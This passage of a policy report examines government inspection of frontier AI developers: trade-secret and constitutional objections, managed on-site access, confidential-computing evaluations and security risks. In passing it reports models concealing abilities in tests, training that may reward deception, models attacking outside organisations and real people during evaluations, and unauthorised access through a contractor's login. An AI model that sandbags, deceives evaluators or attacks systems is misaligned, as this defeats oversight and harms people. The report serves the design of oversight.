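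Finding the people would take longer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. An agency that hired 216 people in a year would take many of them from METR, Apollo and the companies' own safety teams, weakening the groups it would need to help check its work. It could start by assigning 25 people to each of the two or three developers closest to a danger threshold, then expand as it trained more inspectors.

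## Trade secrets and constitutional limits

Inspectors working inside a frontier developer would soon learn secrets that are very valuable to its competitors. Developers can object that a legal duty to admit inspectors puts those secrets at risk. In the United States, they can also argue that the duty violates the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches, and the First restricts laws that force people or companies to speak.

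### What could leak, and to whom

A developer's training methods are often its most valuable secrets. They include the tasks it sets a model during reinforcement learning, how it scores the answers, and the lessons from many failed experiments. A competitor who learned them could skip months of work. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's report.

A halt decision needs only part of what a developer wants to protect.

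| Secret | What a halt decision needs | What can usually stay covered |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and what changed before a jump in capability | Code and settings that only make training cheaper |
| Training data | Samples, and searches for material linked to dangerous abilities or deception | Suppliers, prices and the full mix of sources |
| Architecture | Enough to run the model, read its internal activity and check computing use | Design choices that only improve speed or cost |
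| Unreleased capabilities | Full results for dangerous abilities and AI research | Results for ordinary commercial skills |
| Product plans | Dates of internal use and release, and the model's permissions | Prices, customers and marketing |

Training methods and data are the hardest to separate in this way, because examiners can't understand a model's aims without knowing what its training rewarded.

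The harm from disclosing a trade secret depends on who receives it. An inspector who reads a training method and keeps it confidential does not hurt the developer's market position. If a rival reads it, the developer loses its lead over that rival. Publication gives the method to every rival and ends its legal protection, since a trade secret remains property only while its owner keeps it secret. A leaked method could also help a careless developer build a dangerous model, so an authority worried about loss of control has its own reason to protect it.

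Rivals can benefit from a company's trade secrets without seeing its documents. An inspector who noticed an efficient technique at one company might suggest it at another, or the agency might write it into a safety standard.

### Pesticide data and cigarette ingredients

A developer bringing a takings claim would argue that trade secrets are property, that their value lies in the owner's right to exclude others, and that a law forcing the owner to share them destroys that right. On this argument, the government must pay compensation, which could reach billions of dollars for a frontier training method.

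The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. It objected to the agency publishing the data and using them to assess competitors' applications.

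The justices considered the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. The statute did not guarantee confidentiality before October 1972, and it openly allowed disclosure after September 1978, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy in either period. Between those dates, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in that period, or using them for a rival's application, could be a taking. Even for those data, Monsanto could not block the law with an injunction, because it could sue for compensation afterwards.

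If a statute promised AI developers more secrecy than Congress meant to give them, the government might have to pay for breaking the promise. The statute should therefore list from the start who may receive a trade secret and for what purpose, including the officials who decide on a halt, the courts that review their decisions, and inspectors who compare one developer with another.

An access law that said nothing about confidentiality would be legally risky. For the years before 1972, the Supreme Court majority relied partly on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, found that reasoning puzzling. AI developers could add that their industry has no such history.

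Monsanto also gave up its data in exchange for a registration that let it sell pesticides. The same logic supports requiring access as a condition of releasing a model, but it is weaker for inspections during training, when the developer is not asking for permission to sell anything. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop, and it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A government defending an AI statute would want evidence that frontier training is more like selling dangerous pesticides than selling raisins.

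In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity and let the state publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Two of the three judges found the law unconstitutional, for different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella weighed the possible loss of brands worth billions against weak evidence that publication would help anyone. Judge Bruce Selya thought the companies' reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case. Neither accepted that the state could demand the secrets as a condition of selling cigarettes there.

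The same companies had been giving Texas the ingredient lists for each brand and had never challenged the Texas law, which barred the publication of trade secrets. That doesn't prove the Texas law was constitutional, but Torruella cited it as an alternative that might have met Massachusetts' goals. Confidential inspection of AI models would be much more like the Texas scheme than the Massachusetts one. The decision binds only federal courts in Puerto Rico and part of New England, and no other judge joined Torruella's balancing of interests.

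### The inspector's desk

An embedded evaluator raises a separate property question by occupying space in the developer's building. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a California regulation letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking in itself (SCOTUSblog, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*). The owner therefore need not show that the visits caused economic damage. AI evaluators would be on site more often than the organisers were allowed to be, every working day of the year.

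However, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the government may require health and safety inspections as a condition of permits and licences, according to Howe, in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*. The condition must have an "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality" to the regulation behind it, as OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* explains. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the decision as also allowing access that averts a risk to the public.

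Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, was less confident and listed inspection laws that the new rule might threaten, from food safety to preschool licensing, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. A developer could build on his argument by saying that it needs no licence to train a model, so it gets nothing in return for admitting inspectors.

Congress could respond by requiring developers to register before starting a large training run and to grant access as a condition of registration. It should tie each right of access to a stated danger. Testing a checkpoint for the ability to evade control is clearly connected to preventing loss of control, but reading next year's price list is not. A court might still say, as in the raisin case, that permission to carry on a lawful business is not a benefit. The government would have a stronger case if registration also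 gave the developer a separate benefit, such as protection from overlapping state inspections.

If a court found a taking, the government could keep the inspectors in place and pay compensation. At $20,000 a year for each desk, space for 25 inspectors would cost $500,000 a year, compared with about $10 million for their pay and overheads. The developer would probably claim more for disruption, and far more if a trade secret leaked.

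### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises and records as well as homes. A developer could argue that examining its models and logs is a search, that a search normally needs a judge's approval, and that a standing right of access would let officials search at will.

In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), an Idaho electrical and plumbing business refused to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the business but set a low standard for the warrant. The agency does not need to suspect a violation and only has to show that the inspection meets reasonable standards set by law or by the agency. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) suggests the reasoning could apply equally to other inspection laws, though the Court said the outcome for each law would depend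 on its enforcement needs and privacy guarantees.

An AI agency could meet that standard fairly easily by showing a judge a published schedule under which each registered run is tested every 14 days, and asking for a warrant covering the whole run. It is less clear whether one warrant could authorise months of daily presence, since Barlow's concerned a single visit and a judge might want the agency to renew the warrant.

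Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection against inspections without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard because people in such industries can expect less privacy. These inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest, inspecting without a warrant is necessary to serve that interest, and the statute makes inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

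Frontier AI development's short history does not necessarily prevent it from counting as closely regulated. The Supreme Court found that vehicle dismantling qualified, even though it accepted that New York's rules for dismantlers were fairly recent. But it treated dismantling as a new branch of the long-regulated trade in scrap and second-hand goods, and AI has no comparable predecessor. The threshold may still be low, since the dissenters complained that the majority had found close regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes".

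The exception has since narrowed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. A hotel owner who refused could face six months in jail. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It added that hotels, unlike those industries, are not intrinsically dangerous. Little reads this as limiting the exception to intrinsically dangerous businesses.

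Lower courts have been more willing to treat industries as closely regulated. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business after Patel. A government lawyer could argue that an industry whose own leaders warn of catastrophe should also qualify. But most of the rules now governing frontier developers concern published frameworks and incident reports, which are a weak basis for calling the industry closely regulated. A new inspection law probably could not make up for the lack of regulatory history by itself, and Los Angeles did not argue in Patel that its inspection ordinance alone made hotels closely regulated. The case for including AI would be much stronger after some years of federal licensing.

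Congress can avoid the question by letting developers take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty, which the hotel owners could not do. This requirement is modest because an inspector can issue an administrative subpoena, often a simple form, without suspecting a violation, and a hearing is necessary only if the company objects. Agencies held about 335 such subpoena powers in 2002, according to a Justice Department count that the Supreme Court cited.

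The city argued that hotels would use the delay to falsify their registers. The justices replied that police could guard a register until the hearing, or get a warrant without telling the owner. An AI agency would need a faster equivalent, because someone can delete a log in seconds. The agency could require developers to preserve all requested material automatically, and could later compare that material with the log fingerprints it receives every day.

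Court review would add to the detection delay. In the earlier example with tests every 14 days, a two-week review would move the latest decision from day 31 to day 45, still 15 days before training ended. A company that objected to every request could cause longer delays, so the statute could have a judge settle the general terms of access once a year and leave only narrow disputes about particular requests for later.

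### Speech and safety reports

AI developers have already invoked the First Amendment against disclosure laws. They argue that a company's report is speech, that the Constitution also protects the right not to speak, and that the government needs a good justification for requiring a report.

xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The complaint called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On speech, xAI relied on the test that courts apply to restrictions on commercial speech, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. To pass it, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

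In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend California's AB 2013 during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training data summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance must reveal secrets. The firm thinks the takings claim may be stronger for systems built before the law existed, since their developers had no warning. xAI then challenged Colorado's AI Act in April (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the California suit worth following as a preview of constitutional arguments, even though the law is modest.

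An inspection law that kept its findings confidential would be easier to defend against the takings claim than AB 2013, which requires publication. Confidentiality would help less against the speech claim. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), a trade association of internet companies challenged a California law that made businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Officials could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The Ninth Circuit still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and pushed them to censor it.

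A safety case might face a similar challenge because it requires a developer to argue in writing about how dangerous its model is. The government could reply that a model's ability to copy itself is a technical property of a product, whereas California had asked for judgments about other people's speech. This distinction is good, but no court has yet applied it to a frontier model.

Inspectors who test the model themselves largely avoid the compelled-speech problem, because a developer that hands over a checkpoint, an access log or an electricity bill is not expressing a view. The safest statute would require developers to provide existing records and access to models, and to write new material only about facts such as the date a training run began. If the authority wanted a safety case, it could let the developer choose between writing one and accepting more tests.

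### Keeping secrets after the inspection

Developers will want assurance that officials will protect the secrets they receive. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, government employees already face up to a year in prison and dismissal for unauthorised disclosure. But the Supreme Court held in Monsanto that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, because an agency can still disclose whatever another law allows. The Act also applies to government staff, whereas some AI examiners may work for private evaluators. Congress closed a similar gap in pesticide law by extending criminal penalties to contractors. An AI statute could do the same, with a clear exception for inspectors who warn the halt authority of danger.

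The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts confidential commercial information, but an agency may still have to defend each refusal in court. Bank examination reports have their own exemption, and AI inspection files could have one too. The authority should still publish the outcome of each inspection, including the threshold it applied and whether the model crossed it, so that outsiders can tell whether it is doing its job.

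Officials could misuse a trade secret without leaking it, so the statute could limit secondary use by barring them from using a developer's methods to build government models, negotiate contracts or help a competitor. It should still allow them to compare companies' risks and to prosecute anyone who lies to an inspector. A firm line between inspection and ordinary criminal investigation would also help in court, because the relaxed rules for administrative searches depend on the searches having a main purpose other than crime control. Employees, unlike companies, can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. They would have less reason to refuse if prosecutors could not use truthful answers against them.

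Inspectors could also take trade secrets with them when they change jobs. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they have supervised, a rule meant to prevent favouritism. For trade secrets, the greater concern is an inspector joining a rival of the developer they inspected. California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so a federal statute would need to ban such moves directly. A two-year ban would cover several generations of models, but it would deter recruits who could earn far more in industry. Paying inspectors for part of the waiting period would make it easier to hire them.

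Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already contains several of these protections. It requires officials, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must secure what they collect and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act makes exceptions for disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

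Article 78 restricts how officials handle information, but it does not let a provider withhold a document merely because it is secret. A provider could still argue that a request goes beyond what is strictly necessary. The duty to delete could be a problem in a halt case because an appeal might depend on old checkpoints and logs. To keep them, the Commission would have to explain why it still needed them.

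EU staff must keep professional secrets even after they leave. For two years after leaving, they must also tell their institution about new jobs, and it can forbid any that conflict with its interests. Companies can challenge Commission decisions in the EU courts, but a decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. This rule would suit a halt authority, because a company could get a hearing but could not delay a halt merely by filing a case.

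### How chemical inspectors handle secrets

Chemical companies faced the same problem when states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Inspectors needed to look for nerve agents without learning how a company made a profitable pesticide. Under the convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival there.

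During those hours the two sides negotiate managed access. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains substances relevant to the convention, so it doesn't reveal the rest of a formula. In a sensitive complex, inspectors may choose a certain number of buildings at random, and in exceptional cases only one named inspector may enter a particular room. A state that covers something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

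The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and the United States wrote those rules into its implementing law of 1998. Officials must ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty, originally up to $25,000 a day, and possibly prison. The law also exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests and lets owners sue the United States if an inspection takes their property.

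International inspectors have carried out thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rules for routine visits therefore have a much better record. They are also the better legal model for AI, because requiring probable cause would prevent officials from testing a checkpoint for danger until they had evidence of wrongdoing.

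Suppose the authority wants to know whether a checkpoint can complete at least half of a set of AI research tasks, and the developer wants to hide how it trained the model. Managed access could work as follows:

1. The authority puts the question in writing, and the developer lists what it wants to cover, such as its training code and scoring rules.
2. Inspectors compute the checkpoint's fingerprint and match it to the register. Their software displays only the fingerprint, so they do not see the model's design.
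3. Staff close their training dashboards and hide file names or notes that would give away the method.
4. Inspectors run tasks that the developer has not seen. They read the model's working on site, because a rival could learn from long extracts how to imitate the model.
5. If the score is low, they fine-tune a copy on their own examples to see whether the model has been hiding an ability. The developer's software does this without showing the settings of the original training.
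6. Inspectors leave with the score, the fingerprint and a record of the test. The developer may ask them to remove a covered secret from their notes, but it cannot alter the score.

If a developer had tampered with four of 40 checkpoints and inspectors chose ten at random, they would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. They would still have to recognise the tampering when they tested that checkpoint.

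The method works well here because the authority has asked a narrow question. It works less well for questions about a model's aims, since the scoring rules the developer has redacted may explain why the model behaves well in tests. One or two named inspectors could read those rules in a closed room and report only whether the rules rewarded deception. Someone from another team should also read them, because the authority would otherwise depend on one person's judgment of evidence it could not see.

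### Provisions a court might strike down

None of these objections is likely to defeat a carefully written duty to give the government confidential access. The trade-secret objection is a reason for managed access and strict confidentiality. The takings cases mainly affect how Congress words its promises and whether it must pay. The search cases require a warrant or a chance to object, and favour regular schedules over visits whenever an inspector chooses.

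A court might well strike down a clause that let the agency publish training methods whenever publication might help the public, or one that punished a company on the spot for asking a judge to review a demand. A duty to write opinions about risk would also be open to challenge. So would a right to search every file and message in the building without a warrant, unless AI came to count as a closely regulated industry. The law is least settled on embedded access to a company that has no licence and sells nothing, because the Supreme Court relied heavily on permits and licences when it approved inspections.

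Delay in court may be a greater danger to an AI inspection law than being struck down in the end. Massachusetts passed its tobacco law in 1996, a district court blocked the ingredient reports in December 1997, and the First Circuit did not finish the case until December 2002. A five-year injunction would make an AI inspection law useless for most of the models it was written to cover. Congress could reduce that risk by leaving out the doubtful provisions, or by stating that the rest of the law stays in force if a court suspends any of them.

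## Security risks created by government access

Inspecting a model creates new opportunities to steal it, because a thief can target each additional copy, network connection or person with access. A government may also misuse lawfully obtained access to conduct surveillance or hacking, favour some companies, or put pressure on others. Tighter security reduces the risk of theft but does not address this misuse, so the two risks need separate safeguards.

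### How well developers protect their weights now

Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and beyond the reach of a halt order. The usual standard for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The report identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. At level 3, a developer can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state.

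Security reviews described in the *Financial Times* on 4 December rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But according to Anthropic's own August risk report, its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and no frontier developer met that bar. Defences against the most capable states need buildings and hardware that take years to plan, so any inspection scheme introduced soon would have to work with weaker defences.

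Developers, evaluators and governments have all had breaches. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that it kept using the model regularly. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's environment. The group is not reported to have obtained the model's weights.

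Governments have a poor security record too. American officials now think that hackers tied to China most likely breached systems used by the CIA and the FBI (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*), though it is unclear how serious the breaches were. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korean state hackers, spread around the world using an attack tool that the NSA had built and lost control of.

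### Three ways to run a test

An institute that receives its own copy of the weights, as the NSA would under Senator Warner's July bill, can test the model with secret questions that the developer doesn't see. A classified facility with no internet connection might also protect the weights better than the company does. But if five developers each had two training runs and sent a checkpoint from each run every 14 days, the authority would receive about 260 sets of weights a year. It would also hold every leading developer's work in one place, where a single break-in could expose all of it.

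Remote queries avoid this because the weights stay with the developer, who can also limit how much data can be sent out. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. A million 1,000-word answers take up about six gigabytes, or 0.6% as much, so a limit that allows testing can still prevent anyone from stealing the weights quickly.

Even when examiners work remotely, outsiders can still reach the model through an examiner's login, as the Mythos Preview case showed. Examiners often use versions with reduced safeguards, so an outsider can do more harm with an examiner's login than with a customer's. Remote examiners also see less than other examiners, unless the developer separately gives them access to the model's internals and the company's records.

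Inspectors who test models on the developer's premises need no new copy of the weights and can collect all six kinds of evidence for a halt decision if the law allows. The main new risk comes from what they learn. In a follow-up study on protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, RAND identified 44 ways to attack them. RAND found insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely, but considered the problem manageable.

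On-site inspectors would also be new insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covers attacks by any sophisticated insider. Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A foreign intelligence service that recruited an inspector would therefore have a route that the company does not claim to defend. The authority would have to vet its inspectors thoroughly and limit how many of them knew the secrets of more than one developer.

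| Arrangement | New exposure | Evidence still obtainable | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent to an institute | A complete copy, in transit and in storage | Capability, and what the weights and internals reveal about aims | Company records on research, internal use, incidents and computing |
| Remote queries | Logins, test questions and answers | Capability, and some behaviour that bears on aims | Internals and all company records |
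| Tests on the developer's premises | Training methods and other know-how that inspectors learn | All six kinds, if the law covers records and staff | Results of classified tests that cannot run on company machines |

Dangerous test results need protection under every access arrangement. A transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen, or a working attack on common software, may fill only a few pages and is much easier to smuggle out than a terabyte of weights. Inspectors could keep full transcripts on an isolated machine at the test site and send the authority only a score and a short description. The authority could request the transcript if it was considering a halt.

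The model itself can also do damage during a test. A misconfiguration in another company's evaluation environment let Claude models break into outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then attacked real people. In both cases, the models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. An institute that receives a model's weights becomes solely responsible for containing it, often with less experience than the developer.

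On-site testing is therefore the best default for a halt authority. The authority can run routine capability tests through remote queries, and it could reserve transfers for classified tests that it cannot run any other way.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Confidential computing could make some transfers unnecessary. It uses an enclave, a sealed area of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. In a step called attestation, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and each side checks that record before entering anything secret. The developer then loads the model's weights into the enclave, the examiner loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

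In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested a secure enclave for AI evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Both sides first published mock versions of their material so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the originals. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code before it ran. For safety, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology questions as stand-ins for sensitive material. The computation took 71 seconds of the 28-minute process, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

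In August 2026 Google DeepMind repeated the exercise with material that was actually confidential. The nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) points out that this also stops a developer from training its next model on the test. An agency could use the same method to ask a model hosted by its developer classified questions without revealing them to the developer.

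The pilot is an advance, but it used a small model that Google had already released. Trask and colleagues listed problems an authority would face with a larger one. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and the timing of the traffic between them could leak information about its design. In the 2024 test, the outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture.

Enclaves also have weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and showed that the keys could be used to undermine Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer hosting the test would have. An authority worried about a dishonest developer should therefore put the machines in a room that neither side can enter alone.

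Approving code in advance works better for a fixed set of questions than for an investigation. An examiner who notices something odd in a model's internal activity will want to follow it up at once, but under the 2024 procedure the code for each new idea would need another review. Examiners also cannot use an enclave to learn who uses a model inside the company, what its staff think of it, or whether another run is under way elsewhere.

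Governments and companies are working on the technical gaps. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The security company Irregular has worked with Anthropic on how to run a model while protecting its weights with confidential computing. The British government has issued a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asking chip makers, cloud providers and others what they can offer. For now, enclaves are a promising way to run sensitive question sets, but they can't replace on-site inspectors.

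### When the examiner wants the capability

Better security does not protect a model from an agency that has authorised access to it. In the United States this concern centres on the NSA, the country's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, which is part of the defence department. The White House order of June 2026 lets the NSA's director set the classified testing threshold and has the agency help create a clearinghouse that discovers and validates software vulnerabilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it notable that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, has the final say on the threshold, and points out that the public cannot comment on the criteria.

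In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework's tests measure offensive capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A model that scores high could threaten the public and also be very useful to the agency testing it.

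A conflict of this kind has already arisen over encryption. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption (VandeHei, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Reuters reported that all three companies paused it at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). The agency is also considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result and require American security clearances for sensitive research, though Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

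The government has a good case for acting. A method that broke common encryption would endanger banks, hospitals and the state's own secrets, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work. The NSA also warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, so it did not keep the weakness to itself. But an agency that learns of a flaw first could exploit it for months before warning anyone, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months.

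VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, although he considers the government's handling of encryption smart. If his account is right, the American system is closer to licensing than the White House has said. Secret review may well have stopped something dangerous, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected a model because it was unsafe, because its developer was out of favour, or because they wanted its abilities for themselves.

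A conflict of interest could distort an agency's decision about whether to halt development. If the agency relied on the model for its own operations, it would be reluctant to find the model too dangerous to use. An agency that wanted to keep a capability from others might exaggerate the danger of releasing it, while letting development continue for its own benefit. In both cases the model would keep running, which a halt for loss of control is meant to prevent.

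Officials can also favour particular companies. The June order lets the government help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early. Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors.

The defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government might pressure a developer. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage military systems. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures because they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined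 to suspend a related designation.

The dispute was about how the military could use a product, and Anthropic had not refused an inspection. But the NSA belongs to the same department, so a company in Anthropic's position would have to give its next model to an agency whose parent department was trying to punish it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, presents the government's early access to models and its June export-control order as signs of how much control Washington can exert over any AI company.

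### Limits on the inspectors

The most effective way to reduce these conflicts would be to separate inspection from intelligence work. A civilian body would test models and decide on halts, and the NSA would advise it on hacking and encryption. The drawback is that the civilian body would have less expertise. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. This undervalues CAISI's experience with frontier models but is probably right about code-breaking. The NSA could write the secret test questions, CAISI staff with clearances could run them, and the NSA could receive the scores without getting access to the model.

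Governments have found it hard to separate defensive security work from offensive work. In 2013 a US presidential review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and offensive directorates.

A purpose limit would bar officials from using an inspected model, or anything learned from it, for intelligence, military operations or ordinary policing. An agency that wanted to use the model for those purposes would have to buy access under a contract the company could refuse. The limit is harder to apply when a test uncovers a flaw in somebody else's software. A statute could require inspectors to tell the software's maker within seven days unless a body outside the intelligence agencies allowed a delay. The United States already has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but the NSA, an intelligence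 agency, provides its secretariat.

Logging every question inspectors ask, every file they open and everything they copy would help to enforce a purpose limit, although a log cannot record what an inspector remembers and tells a colleague. A developer that kept the log could learn the test questions from it, and an agency that kept it could hide its own misconduct. A better arrangement would be an encrypted log that only a court or an independent inspector general could open, after a complaint or at random.

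Outside reviewers could compare those logs with the agency's stated purposes and publish each year how many models it had examined, delayed and rejected. Their independence would need strong protection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism surveillance, lost its quorum in January 2025 after President Trump removed three of its members. Judges are much harder to remove, so a court should have the final say on serious complaints. Reviewers usually find misuse only after it has happened, whereas separation gives the inspecting body less reason to misuse a model.

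### The cost of staying out

Keeping inspectors out also has a security drawback. Anthropic and RAND disagree about how well Anthropic protects its model weights, and nobody outside the company can settle the disagreement because RAND had no access to Anthropic's systems. An inspector could examine those systems and test them with a simulated attack.

Weak safeguards can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' chats, which totaled 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. An outside examiner with a contractor's account could have found it by sending a few prohibited requests. Britain's AI Security Institute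 already works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities and strengthen their safeguards, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

As a rough example, suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and fixing the problems inspectors find would cut this to 8%. Inspection then makes theft less likely overall, and is worthwhile on security grounds alone, if the chance of theft through the inspectors stays below about 2.2%. If the developer started with only a 2% chance and inspection reduced it by the same fraction, the limit would be about 0.4%. Inspectors can therefore reduce the risk most at poorly protected companies, while a well-protected company has better grounds for objecting to an extra copy of its weights.

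Nobody has published reliable values for these probabilities. The result depends on how often states have already tried to steal weights, how many employees now have access to them, and whether government facilities would resist theft better than the companies' own. The risk of misuse is no easier to estimate, because the rules for the NSA's access are secret and outsiders do not know whether the agency's own operations have used a model it received for testing. An authority could learn some of this at little risk by first inspecting each developer's security on site, and accepting transferred weights only after outsiders had tested its own defences in the same way.

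## Access to models developed in another country

A treaty that could halt AI development would need findings about every developer near the danger threshold, but a national institute can compel evidence only from companies within its country's jurisdiction. Most frontier developers are American, and most of the others are Chinese. Some span several countries, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If it rented chips in a third country, the evidence could be split among three jurisdictions.

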